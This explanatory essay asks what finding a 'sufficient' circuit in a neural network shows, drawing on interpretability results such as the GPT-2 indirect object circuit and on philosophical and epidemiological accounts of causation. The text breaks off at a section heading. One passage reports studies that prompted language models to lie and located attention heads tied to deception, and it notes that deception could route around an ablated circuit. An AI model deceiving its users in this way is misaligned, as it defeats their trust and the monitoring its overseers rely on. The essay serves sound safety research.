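# What a sufficient circuit in a neural network does and does not show about safety

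## What is a circuit, and when is it sufficient?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose as the explanation of one of the network's behaviours. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network. If the behaviour survives, they call the circuit sufficient for it. Much of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety, where people hope that finding the parts of a network that produce a dangerous behaviour, such as deception, would let them monitor those parts or switch them off. Whether sufficiency supports that hope depends on what else in the network could produce the same behaviour.

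### From a transformer to a graph

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

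No part of a layer overwrites the vector. Each part computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ on the stream h as two additions:

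h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention term is a sum with one entry per head. The final state of the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP across all layers. The model computes its logits from this total. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any head or MLP is the sum of everything that earlier parts have added. The model therefore forms a graph, with the parts as nodes and a connection wherever one part's output enters another's input. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw connections from each part to every part in later layers, from each head to the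 MLP in its own layer, and from everything to the output. This gives about 32,500 connections, counting each head's three inputs separately. A component is any piece of such a graph that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP, a single neuron or a connection, and a circuit is a subset of the components.

Newer work often uses finer nodes. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, with units that are easier to interpret, and trace a graph through those units for a single prompt. The substitute only approximates the original MLPs, so a circuit found in it may cover only part of what the model does.

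### Running a circuit on its own

The field's standard example is the indirect object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader expects "Mary". They generated prompts like this by filling fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

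A circuit-only run on this task goes as follows.

1. Fix the task, as a set of prompts and a score: here the sentences and the logit difference.
2. Choose a circuit, say twenty heads.
3. Give the model a prompt and, as the computation proceeds, overwrite the output of every component outside the circuit with a value that carries no information about the answer.
4. Compare the resulting score with that of the intact model on the same prompts.

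This overwriting is called ablation, and there are several kinds of replacement value. Zero ablation uses zeros. It is simple but crude, since later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which uses a component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The average therefore preserves information about the grammar and the need for a name, but not about which name is correct. Resample ablation uses the component's activity from one other prompt, such as a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. It is a form of patching, the general technique of copying activity from one run into another, which can either corrupt a normal run (noising) or repair a corrupted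 one (denoising).

The choice of replacement value partly decides what the circuit has to do. For the indirect object task, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, suggest using zeros if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and means if it only has to pick the right name once a name is due. They also examine a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a short program, which computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x's. The program uses one connection only for information about token positions. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, because positions are the same for every input, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection necessary. The network and prompts are the same in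 both tests but the correct circuit differs, so a circuit is sufficient only relative to a stated way of ablating the rest of the network.

The result also depends on what counts as "the rest". After a search method has selected particular connections, a strict test keeps only those, while a lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests on a copying task in five models and found that the lenient test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

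Researchers call the agreement between circuit and model faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a normalised version:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the average score, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.4, and the circuit alone 3.1. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the gap between the empty and full models. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty model, and 1 means that it matches the full one. Faithfulness can exceed 1, for example when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Such a circuit might reach a logit difference of 4.9,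 which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. It would then perform better than the full model, which makes it a less accurate copy.

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still fail on some prompts. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 7.6 on one and 0.4 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4.0, so its faithfulness is exactly 1, but on the second prompt it does no better than the empty model. A more faithful circuit can also perform worse than a less faithful one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same search method and reports pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out prompts. In one group of such pairs, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

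### The indirect object circuit of 2022

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is old, and the model is tiny by current standards, but later researchers have used this circuit as a test case more than any other. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The researchers counted each head only at particular token positions, and by that count the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

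The circuit's main path has three stages. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the weight that later heads give to "John". Name mover heads then copy the name with the most weight, which is now "Mary". The remaining heads include a second mechanism for detecting the repetition, a few heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed.

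When run alone under mean ablation, the circuit fell 0.46, or 13%, short of the intact model's 3.56. The 87% faithfulness usually quoted for it is the plain ratio of the two scores, without the subtraction in the formula above. The 26 heads suffice given working MLPs. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

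The 87% also depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of means, or ablated at every token position. They also varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit fails to match the model on many individual sentences even though it matches on average.

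Wang and colleagues added two criteria to faithfulness, and they explained why with an imaginary model. In it, two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, run in parallel, and either one is enough to give the right answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of what the model uses.

Completeness requires that the circuit and the model still agree after the same components are knocked out of both. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. In the imaginary model, C₁ fails this test when K is all of C₁, because the circuit then has no components left while the model can still use C₂.

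Minimality requires that, for each component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other components such that removing v after K substantially changes the score. K is removed first because components can be redundant. In the circuit that joins C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ doesn't change the score because C₂ compensates, but removing the same component after C₂ changes it substantially.

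The GPT-2 circuit did reasonably well on minimality: every head shifted the score by at least 1% of the intact model's, though some by little more. On completeness, it passed the easier tests, which used random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, came within 0.1 of the intact model. That made it more faithful than the full circuit, but it was much easier to prove incomplete.

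### Sufficient, necessary, unique

A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated by a stated method. A component is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains it. A sufficient circuit is unique if the only other sufficient circuits are the same circuit with idle components added.

Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness are separate properties. In the imaginary model, C₁ is sufficient, but it is not unique and no part of it is necessary. If both circuits instead depended on one shared head that detects the repeated name, that head would be necessary but not sufficient, because it cannot copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Neither circuit would be unique, even though both would contain a necessary head.

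Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness also require different evidence. Running the circuit alone tests sufficiency. A common test of necessity removes the circuit and checks whether performance drops, but performance can drop for reasons other than the loss of a dedicated mechanism. For circuits made of whole components, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Uniqueness is even harder to establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that it requires ruling out alternative pathways within a defined class of mechanisms, which no single intervention can do. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

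Papers often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. Even the word "the" can mislead. Makou and colleagues note that researchers speak of "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification), as though each task had only one circuit.

The wording of a claim about a circuit matters more for deception than for indirect objects. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely, and searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced its lying. Setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to the rate at which the model errs when not asked to lie. *The Point of No Return* (2026) likewise selects small sets of heads, from 8 to 128 depending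 on the model, as circuits for the commitment to deceive in four reasoning models. To say that such a circuit produces deception is to claim that it is sufficient. It doesn't follow that a model without the circuit will not deceive, unless every route by which the model could deceive passes through the circuit, including routes that none of the test prompts used.

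## How do philosophy and epidemiology analyse sufficient causes?

Philosophers and epidemiologists analyse causes in much the same way. They treat a cause as one part of a combination that is sufficient for the effect, and other combinations may also be sufficient. For example, a house can burn because of faulty wiring or arson, and people who have never smoked can still get lung cancer.

### Mackie's house fire

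The best-known analysis comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. His *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short circuit. They mean that the short circuit, nearby inflammable material and the lack of a well-placed sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit, and that nothing else sufficient to start a fire was present. They don't mean that the short circuit was sufficient by itself, because the fire also depended on the other conditions, or that it was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight.

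Mackie calls a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. In 1965 the N stood for "necessary". Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, uses "non-redundant" when he states the theory of Mackie's 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*. That word is more accurate because a combination may fail when it loses one of its parts, yet work again once something else replaces that part.

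Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, the formula "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is whatever else A needs to produce P, and Y covers the other ways P can come about.

A small model shows how the definition works. Let a behaviour H occur if, and only if,

(A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E).

The letters could be risk factors for a disease or attention heads in a language model. Each bracket is a sufficient pathway, because its two members together produce H and neither does so alone. A is an INUS condition, with B as X and "(A and C) or (D and E)" as Y, and the other four components are INUS conditions too. None of the five is necessary, because none appears in all three brackets. Even A, which appears in two, is not needed when D and E are present. B illustrates the point about the letter N,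 since it is a non-redundant part of "A and B" even though C can take its place.

Some causes are necessary but not sufficient. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus, which plays a part in every case of the disease but doesn't make immune people ill. He notes that people use the definite article for necessary causes. They call the virus "the cause" of yellow fever, but say only that sweets cause tooth decay. Makou and colleagues' complaint about the phrase "the IOI circuit" is also about the word "the".

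Mackie also worked out how much a single experiment can prove. Suppose two situations match in every relevant respect, except that A is active in only one of them, and H occurs only in that one. No pathway is complete in the situation without H. Pathways that don't include A are in the same state in both situations, so none of them is complete in the situation with H either. Since H does occur there, a pathway that includes A must be complete. A is therefore at least an INUS condition, and it may also be necessary, or sufficient alone. The argument assumes only that H has some necessary and sufficient condition made up of factors that the experimenter could have noticed.

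The experimenter doesn't need to know A's partners or the other pathways, which is why Mackie calls the resulting laws "gappy". For the same reason, the experimenter learns nothing about them from the experiment. If only A and B are active at the start, removing A stops H and establishes that A matters, but the result doesn't show what D and E are, because they were inactive throughout. A negative result is even weaker evidence. If A, B, D and E are all active, H continues when A is removed, so it would be wrong to conclude that A is irrelevant.

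### Background conditions

Strictly speaking, hardly any set of conditions is sufficient for an effect. The short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler would not have burned the house down if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the earth a moment later. Mackie answers that people always make causal claims relative to a causal field, a background they take as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) quotes his later description of it as "a background against which the causing goes on". The causal field for a house fire excludes an explosion that destroys the earth.

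The same event can have different causes relative to different causal fields, meaning the backgrounds that causal questions take for granted. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation can't be the answer, because they were all exposed to it. Mackie thinks the choice to treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field is largely arbitrary, as long as it isn't treated as both at once.

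In the model, the choice of background changes which components are sufficient and which are necessary.

| Background held fixed | What H then requires | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E) | No component is sufficient alone, and none is necessary |
| A active | B, or C, or (D and E) | B and C each become sufficient alone |
| D inactive | A, together with B or C | A becomes necessary |
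| A inactive | D and E | D and E both become necessary |

All four rows are true of the same system. Tests of circuits in GPT-2 small also have background conditions. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, so their 26 heads are sufficient when the MLPs are running, just as B is sufficient when A is active.

### Rothman's pies

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a very similar analysis in his 1976 paper *Causes*. He drew each sufficient cause as a pie and each of its component causes as a slice. A person falls ill when every slice of some pie is in place. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, specify that each pie is minimally sufficient, meaning it has no redundant slice. They use the diagram to explain why smoking causes lung cancer in only some people. Some people's genes or earlier experiences make them susceptible, and this fills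 other slices of the pies that contain smoking.

Epidemiologists seldom know every slice, so they usually include one labelled U, for unknown. In the cervical cancer example from the teaching text *Sufficient and Component Cause Diagrams*, one pie contains smoking, infection with the virus HPV and an unknown slice. HPV is a necessary cause because it appears in every pie, while smoking and oral contraceptives are each missing from at least one. For any slice, the text calls the rest of the pie its causal complement.

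Rothman's pies have the same logic as Mackie's formula, but epidemiologists apply them to populations, where they can count cases. The model has three pies of two slices each. Suppose its components are active independently of one another, with these probabilities: A 0.5, B 0.4, C 0.3, D 0.2 and E 0.5. The chance that A is active along with at least one of B and C is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.29. The chance that D and E are both active is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. H fails to occur only when both of these fail, so

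P(H) = 1 − (0.71 × 0.9) = 0.361.

Over 1,000 occasions, H therefore occurs on 361. Removing a component means keeping it inactive on every occasion.

| Component removed | Cases that remain | Cases prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 261 | 72.3% |
| B | 235 | 126 | 34.9% |
| C | 280 | 81 | 22.4% |
| D | 290 | 71 | 19.7% |
| E | 290 | 71 | 19.7% |

The shares add up to about 169%. Sorting the 361 cases by which pies were complete shows why.

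| Complete pies | Cases | Single removals that would prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| A–B only | 126 | A or B |
| A–C only | 81 | A or C |
| A–B and A–C | 54 | A |
| D–E only | 71 | D or E |
| D–E and at least one pie with A | 29 | None |

In 278 of the cases, exactly one pie was complete. Removing either of its slices would have prevented the case, so the sum includes each of these cases twice. It includes another 54 cases once and the remaining 29 not at all, which gives 556 + 54 = 610 prevented cases, although there were 361 cases in total. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes the same effect in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, where 21 of 35 cases of a disease need both smoking and a second exposure. Removing either exposure would prevent all 21.

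Shares of this kind therefore don't divide an effect among its causes. If removing one set of attention heads eliminates 72% of a behaviour, removing other heads may still eliminate far more than 28% of it. In the 29 cases at the bottom of the table, removing any one cause alone doesn't prevent the effect. Preventing it requires removing a blocking set, which is a group of causes, such as A and D, whose joint removal would stop all three pathways.

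The measured strength of a cause also depends on how common its partners are. In the model, H occurs on 62.2% of occasions when A is active and 10% when it is not, so A makes H about six times as likely. If B and C were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, H would occur on 16.2% of occasions when A is active and still on 10% of the others. A would then make H only 1.6 times as likely, even though it works the same way as before. If B were always active, H would occur every time A was active, and A would look sufficient by itself.

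D's effect on H also depends on how often rival pathways produce H. D raises the chance of H from 29% to 64.5%, a gain of 35.5 percentage points. If A were always active, D would raise it from 58% to 79%, a gain of only 21 points, because H would more often have occurred without D. A head's measured effect on one collection of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another, even when the head does the same thing in both.

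### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call a case overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes are present at once. The but-for test, which courts use most often, fails in such cases. Under this test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Since removing just one would not have prevented the fire, the but-for test implies that neither caused it.

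Mackie's own theory also has trouble with this case. On his account, someone who says that A caused H on a particular occasion usually claims that A was active, that its partners were active, and that no pathway without A was complete. The last claim is false when A, B, D and E are all active. Mackie accepted this, and wrote that if two bullets from a firing squad go through a man's heart at the same moment, people hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death. His 1974 book puts the basic idea more simply, saying that a cause is necessary in the circumstances for its effect. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he immediately had to admit that overdetermination causes problems for this version as well.

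Overdetermination is less troublesome when the complete pathways share a part. Mackie imagines a cricketer who is both wicket-keeper and a good batsman. He is injured, so he can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Losing his batting or dropping the catch would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury led to both, so nobody hesitates to call it the cause. In the model, A is like the injury in the 54 cases where both of its pathways are complete and D–E is not. Removing A would prevent all of these cases, while removing only B or only C would prevent none.

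In preemption, there are again two sufficient causes, but one prevents the other from producing the effect. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but her throw is clearly the cause and his is not. The formula "Suzy throws or Billy throws" fits this case as well as one in which both rocks arrive together, so we can't tell whose rock broke the bottle from a formula for when it breaks.

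Mackie discusses a related case in which Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their organisation would have sent other members if they hadn't. As with the backup heads in GPT-2, the alternative route becomes active only if the first one fails. Mackie still counts Smith and Jones's actions as the cause, because no other route was complete when the crime happened.

### Wright's NESS test and Halpern's definition

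In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, developed a test that handles overdetermination. Lawyers call it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition caused a result if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held, and that set was sufficient for the result but would not have been without that condition. When A, B, D and E are all active, A and B pass because each is necessary for the set {A, B} to be sufficient, and D and E pass because the same is true of {D, E}. In the forest example, the lightning and the match are both causes.

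Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". He applies it to one of Wright's examples. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Victoria's death, and neither is sufficient alone, so the test counts the poisoning as a cause. Wright would add to the set the condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the smaller set was already sufficient, since Victoria dies either way. If that condition belongs in the set, it's hard to see why others don't, such as that Victoria was not immune to the poison or that nobody gave her an antidote.

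His solution uses a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. A context fixes everything that the equations take as given. A set of facts is sufficient for an effect if, with those facts held fixed, the equations produce the effect in every context. The set is strongly sufficient if it stays sufficient when we also hold fixed any other facts from the actual occasion. One such fact is that Victoria did not die when the poison would have killed her, because she was already dead. If we hold that fact and the poisoning fixed in a context where nobody shoots her, Victoria lives. The poisoning is therefore not strongly sufficient, and it no longer counts as a cause.

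This works only if the causal model contains a variable that differs depending on which cause produced the death. Similarly, a researcher who records only a neural network's output can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, and has to measure something between the input and the output.

Halpern explicitly defined a "sufficient cause" in later work. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) sets out the definition, which depends on his notion of an actual cause. An actual cause is a smallest set of facts such that changing them, perhaps while holding some other facts as they were, would have removed the effect. A set of facts is a sufficient cause of an effect in a given context if it meets four conditions.

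1. The facts and the effect both actually occurred.
2. At least one of the facts is part of an actual cause of the effect.
3. Bringing about those facts would produce the effect in every context.
4. No smaller part of the set meets the other three conditions.

On one occasion in the model, A, B, D and E are active, C is inactive, and H occurs. The contexts are all possible combinations of active and inactive components. Switching off A and D together would prevent H, but switching off either alone would not, so A is part of an actual cause. Activating A and B together produces H in every context, but activating either alone does not. The pair {A, B} is therefore a sufficient cause, and so is {D, E}. The pair {A, C} is not, because C is inactive.

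Sufficiency in every context is a strict requirement. Halpern gives the example of an election that officials would call off in bad weather. No set of votes is enough to elect anyone in every context, so under his version of the NESS test, a victory on a sunny day has no cause. He therefore allows a version that requires sufficiency only in a chosen set of contexts, and Chockler and Halpern also define explanation relative to such a set. In the model, if the chosen contexts are those in which A is active, then B alone explains H. If the set also includes a context in which A, D and E are inactive, B alone no longer explains H. The chosen contexts serve the same purpose as Mackie's field, but a researcher can list them one by one, like the prompts in a test.

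Even a complete set of equations may not determine what people would call the cause. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. The equations have the same form as those of the forest fire. The victim lives if the assassin doesn't poison the coffee or the bodyguard adds the antidote, just as the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. Yet most people deny that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern accounts for the difference by adding a ranking of how normal situations are, in which poisoned coffee counts as abnormal.

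### Different pies for the same outcomes

If a researcher could test every combination of components and record whether H occurred, the results would be the system's potential outcomes. In 2009 the biostatisticians VanderWeele and Robins developed the mathematics of Rothman's pies and argued that pies are closer to mechanisms than potential outcomes are. For the same reason, different sets of pies can fit the same potential outcomes.

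In a variant of the model, D and E produce H only when neither pathway through A is complete. Its pies are A–B, A–C, one with D, E and the absence of A, and one with D, E and the absence of both B and C. H occurs under the same settings as before, in all 32 combinations of the five components. But in the original system the D–E pathway runs whenever D and E are present, while in the variant it is on standby. An experiment that sets the five components and records only H cannot distinguish the two systems. Requiring that pies have no redundant slices does not help. D and E are enough for H whatever A does, so the rule would delete "absence of A" and turn the variant's pies into the original ones, even if the standby mechanism were the real one.

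Different sets of pies can also fit the same outcomes when no slice is redundant. Suppose an effect occurs whenever three switches, P, Q and R, are not all in the same position. One set of pies is "P on and Q off", "Q on and R off" and "R on and P off". Another is "Q on and P off", "R on and Q off" and "P on and R off". Both sets fit all eight settings of the switches, and neither has a redundant slice. This kind of ambiguity arises only when some pies contain absences. If every slice is the presence of something, as in the A to E model, the outcomes determine the minimal pies, but not whether one pathway is on standby.

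### Mackie's factory hooters

A combination can also be minimally sufficient for an effect without causing it. Mackie discusses a case in which factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then stop work. The hooters do not cause the Londoners to stop. Suppose, though, that the hooters sound only at five o'clock or because of a fault. If they sound and there is no fault, it must be five o'clock, and the Londoners will stop work. These two conditions are therefore sufficient together, though neither is sufficient alone. By the definition, the sounding of the hooters is an INUS condition of the Londoners' stopping work.

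Mackie concluded that his theory was at best incomplete, and in 1974 he added a requirement of causal priority. Roughly, one could in principle have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing the hooters in Manchester would not keep anyone at work in London, so by this test the hooters don't cause the London workers to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackie didn't think his own analysis of causal priority succeeded.

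A reply that needs no such addition came in 2008 from Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, who built on work by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May. Mackie removes redundant parts from each combination, and Baumgartner removes redundant combinations as well. The full list of conditions for the Londoners to leave would be:

(hooters and no fault) or (five o'clock) or (some other reason to leave).

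Dropping the hooters leaves a list of real causes. We can drop them because the other two conditions cover every case in which the Londoners leave. Five o'clock has to stay, because if the hooters have a fault at five, the hooter condition is false but the Londoners still leave. The other reasons have to stay too, since people sometimes leave at three.

The method works only if the real cause is on the list. Investigators who hadn't thought to record the time would have no reason to remove the hooters. Baumgartner therefore requires a cause to stay on the list no matter how many more factors investigators add, but they can't be certain that they have added them all. More recently, Andreas and Günther argued that his theory can't both define causation in entirely non-causal terms and handle the standard test cases.

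Unlike Mackie's observer of the factory hooters, interpretability researchers can intervene on the things they study. If a head's activity merely accompanies a behaviour, ablating the head will usually make no difference to that behaviour. But researchers still choose the list of components to test. If their list omits the real cause or splits it up, as it might with a pattern spread across many neurons, the trimmed list will contain the best available substitute.

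### The neuroscientists' objection

Neuroscientists have been making claims about necessary and sufficient circuits for decades, and some of them think the words do more harm than good. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues this in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, an essay on complex systems in The Transmitter. Neuroscientists usually call a group of neurons necessary for a behaviour if inactivating it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring or stimulating it brings the behaviour back or strengthens it. By that standard, researchers have reported that one brainstem structure is necessary and sufficient for the pattern of a mouse's cries. But a mouse can't cry without lungs or vocal cords, so the structure is not literally sufficient.

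Lindsay concedes that this objection may be trivial, since every experimenter assumes a working body. Her more serious point is that a complex behaviour depends on many circumstances across the brain that are sufficient only together, and neuroscientists almost never know them all. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit works. When stimulating one area produces a behaviour, the experimenter usually doesn't know what state the areas downstream were in, or whether the behaviour would have followed in a different state. Another laboratory with a slightly different set-up might put those areas in a different state and reach the opposite conclusion about the same neurons.

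She mentions a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to speak of "indispensable" and "inducing" neurons instead. She goes further, recommending that researchers stop asking whether a region is sufficient and model the whole process that produces the behaviour, including how it can change. "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", she writes, and researchers should study the conditions.

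Mackie would have agreed that sufficiency is conditional, and his causal field answers part of the objection. A claim that something is sufficient "given a working body" or "given the MLPs" is sound if it includes that condition. Stating the background also removes some apparent contradictions. Two laboratories that disagree about the same neurons may both be right if they assume different backgrounds. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that one connection in a small transformer was necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Researchers who study artificial networks can state the background far more fully than neuroscientists can, because they can read every activation and repeat a run exactly.

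But adding background conditions can make a claim of sufficiency true while making it less informative. In the model, B is sufficient given that A is active, and if enough of the system is counted as background conditions, almost any component that matters will be sufficient for something. A long list of background conditions therefore makes a sufficient circuit less impressive, even when the claim about it is correct.

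Researchers can state the background conditions without knowing how often they will hold in practice, or what happens when they don't. Suppose researchers test the model only when D is inactive. Removing A stops H in every test, so they correctly report that A is necessary for H given that D is inactive. If, in use, D is active a fifth of the time and E is independently active half the time, H will still occur one time in ten with A removed.

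## What do patching and ablation each establish?

The result of patching a component depends on the run in which researchers intervene. If the behaviour occurs in that run, the other components already provide what it requires, but they may not if the behaviour doesn't occur. The same component can therefore appear essential in one run and useless in another. The result also depends on the value that replaces the component's activity.

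### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts. A language model completes the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome" and the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". To noise a component, a researcher does the following.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activity.
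2. Run the model on the clean prompt and measure how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's activity with the saved value. All later components recompute their own activity from the altered input.
4. Check whether the preference for "Rome" has fallen.

In denoising, the researcher instead saves the component's activity on the clean prompt, writes it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the preference for "Rome" comes back. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, noising tests whether the activity is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is "sufficient to restore" it.

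Neither test covers what the two prompts have in common. Both are in English, name a landmark and need a place to complete them. A component that handles any of this has much the same activity on both prompts, so patching it changes little, even if the model could not answer without it. Patching with a corrupted prompt in Italian, "Il Colosseo è dentro", would instead pick out the components that track the language. So when denoising succeeds, the component is sufficient given everything that the two prompts share.

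### One AND and one OR

Heimersheim and Nanda use a component C, which takes input from two others, A and B, to show how noising and denoising differ. A value of 1 stands for a component's activity on the clean prompt, and 0 for its activity on the corrupted one. The behaviour occurs when C is 1.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | Route from the clean run | Route from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
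| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Change nothing | Denoise A and B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Noise A | Denoise B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Noise B | Denoise A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Noise A and B | Change nothing |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom one. Testing one input at a time gives these results for C.

| Intervention | If C is A AND B | If C is A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 1 becomes 0: A found | 1 stays 1: A missed |
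| Noise B | 1 becomes 0: B found | 1 stays 1: B missed |
| Denoise A | 0 stays 0: A missed | 0 becomes 1: A found |
| Denoise B | 0 stays 0: B missed | 0 becomes 1: B found |

Noising A and denoising B produce the same state, with A at 0 and B at 1. The conclusions differ because noising compares that state with the clean run, while denoising compares it with the corrupted run.

The AND has one sufficient pathway with two components, and the OR has two sufficient pathways with one component each. Noising one component stops the behaviour only if every sufficient pathway contains that component. Denoising one component restores the behaviour only if that component alone completes a pathway.

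Denoising can also make a component look more capable than it is. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are there. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's saved activity already reflects the head's work in the clean run, so writing it in restores the answer without the head, even though the neuron could not have computed that activity from random words.

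A circuit-only run is stricter because the components inside the circuit have to recompute their activity, so a circuit containing only the neuron would fail.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

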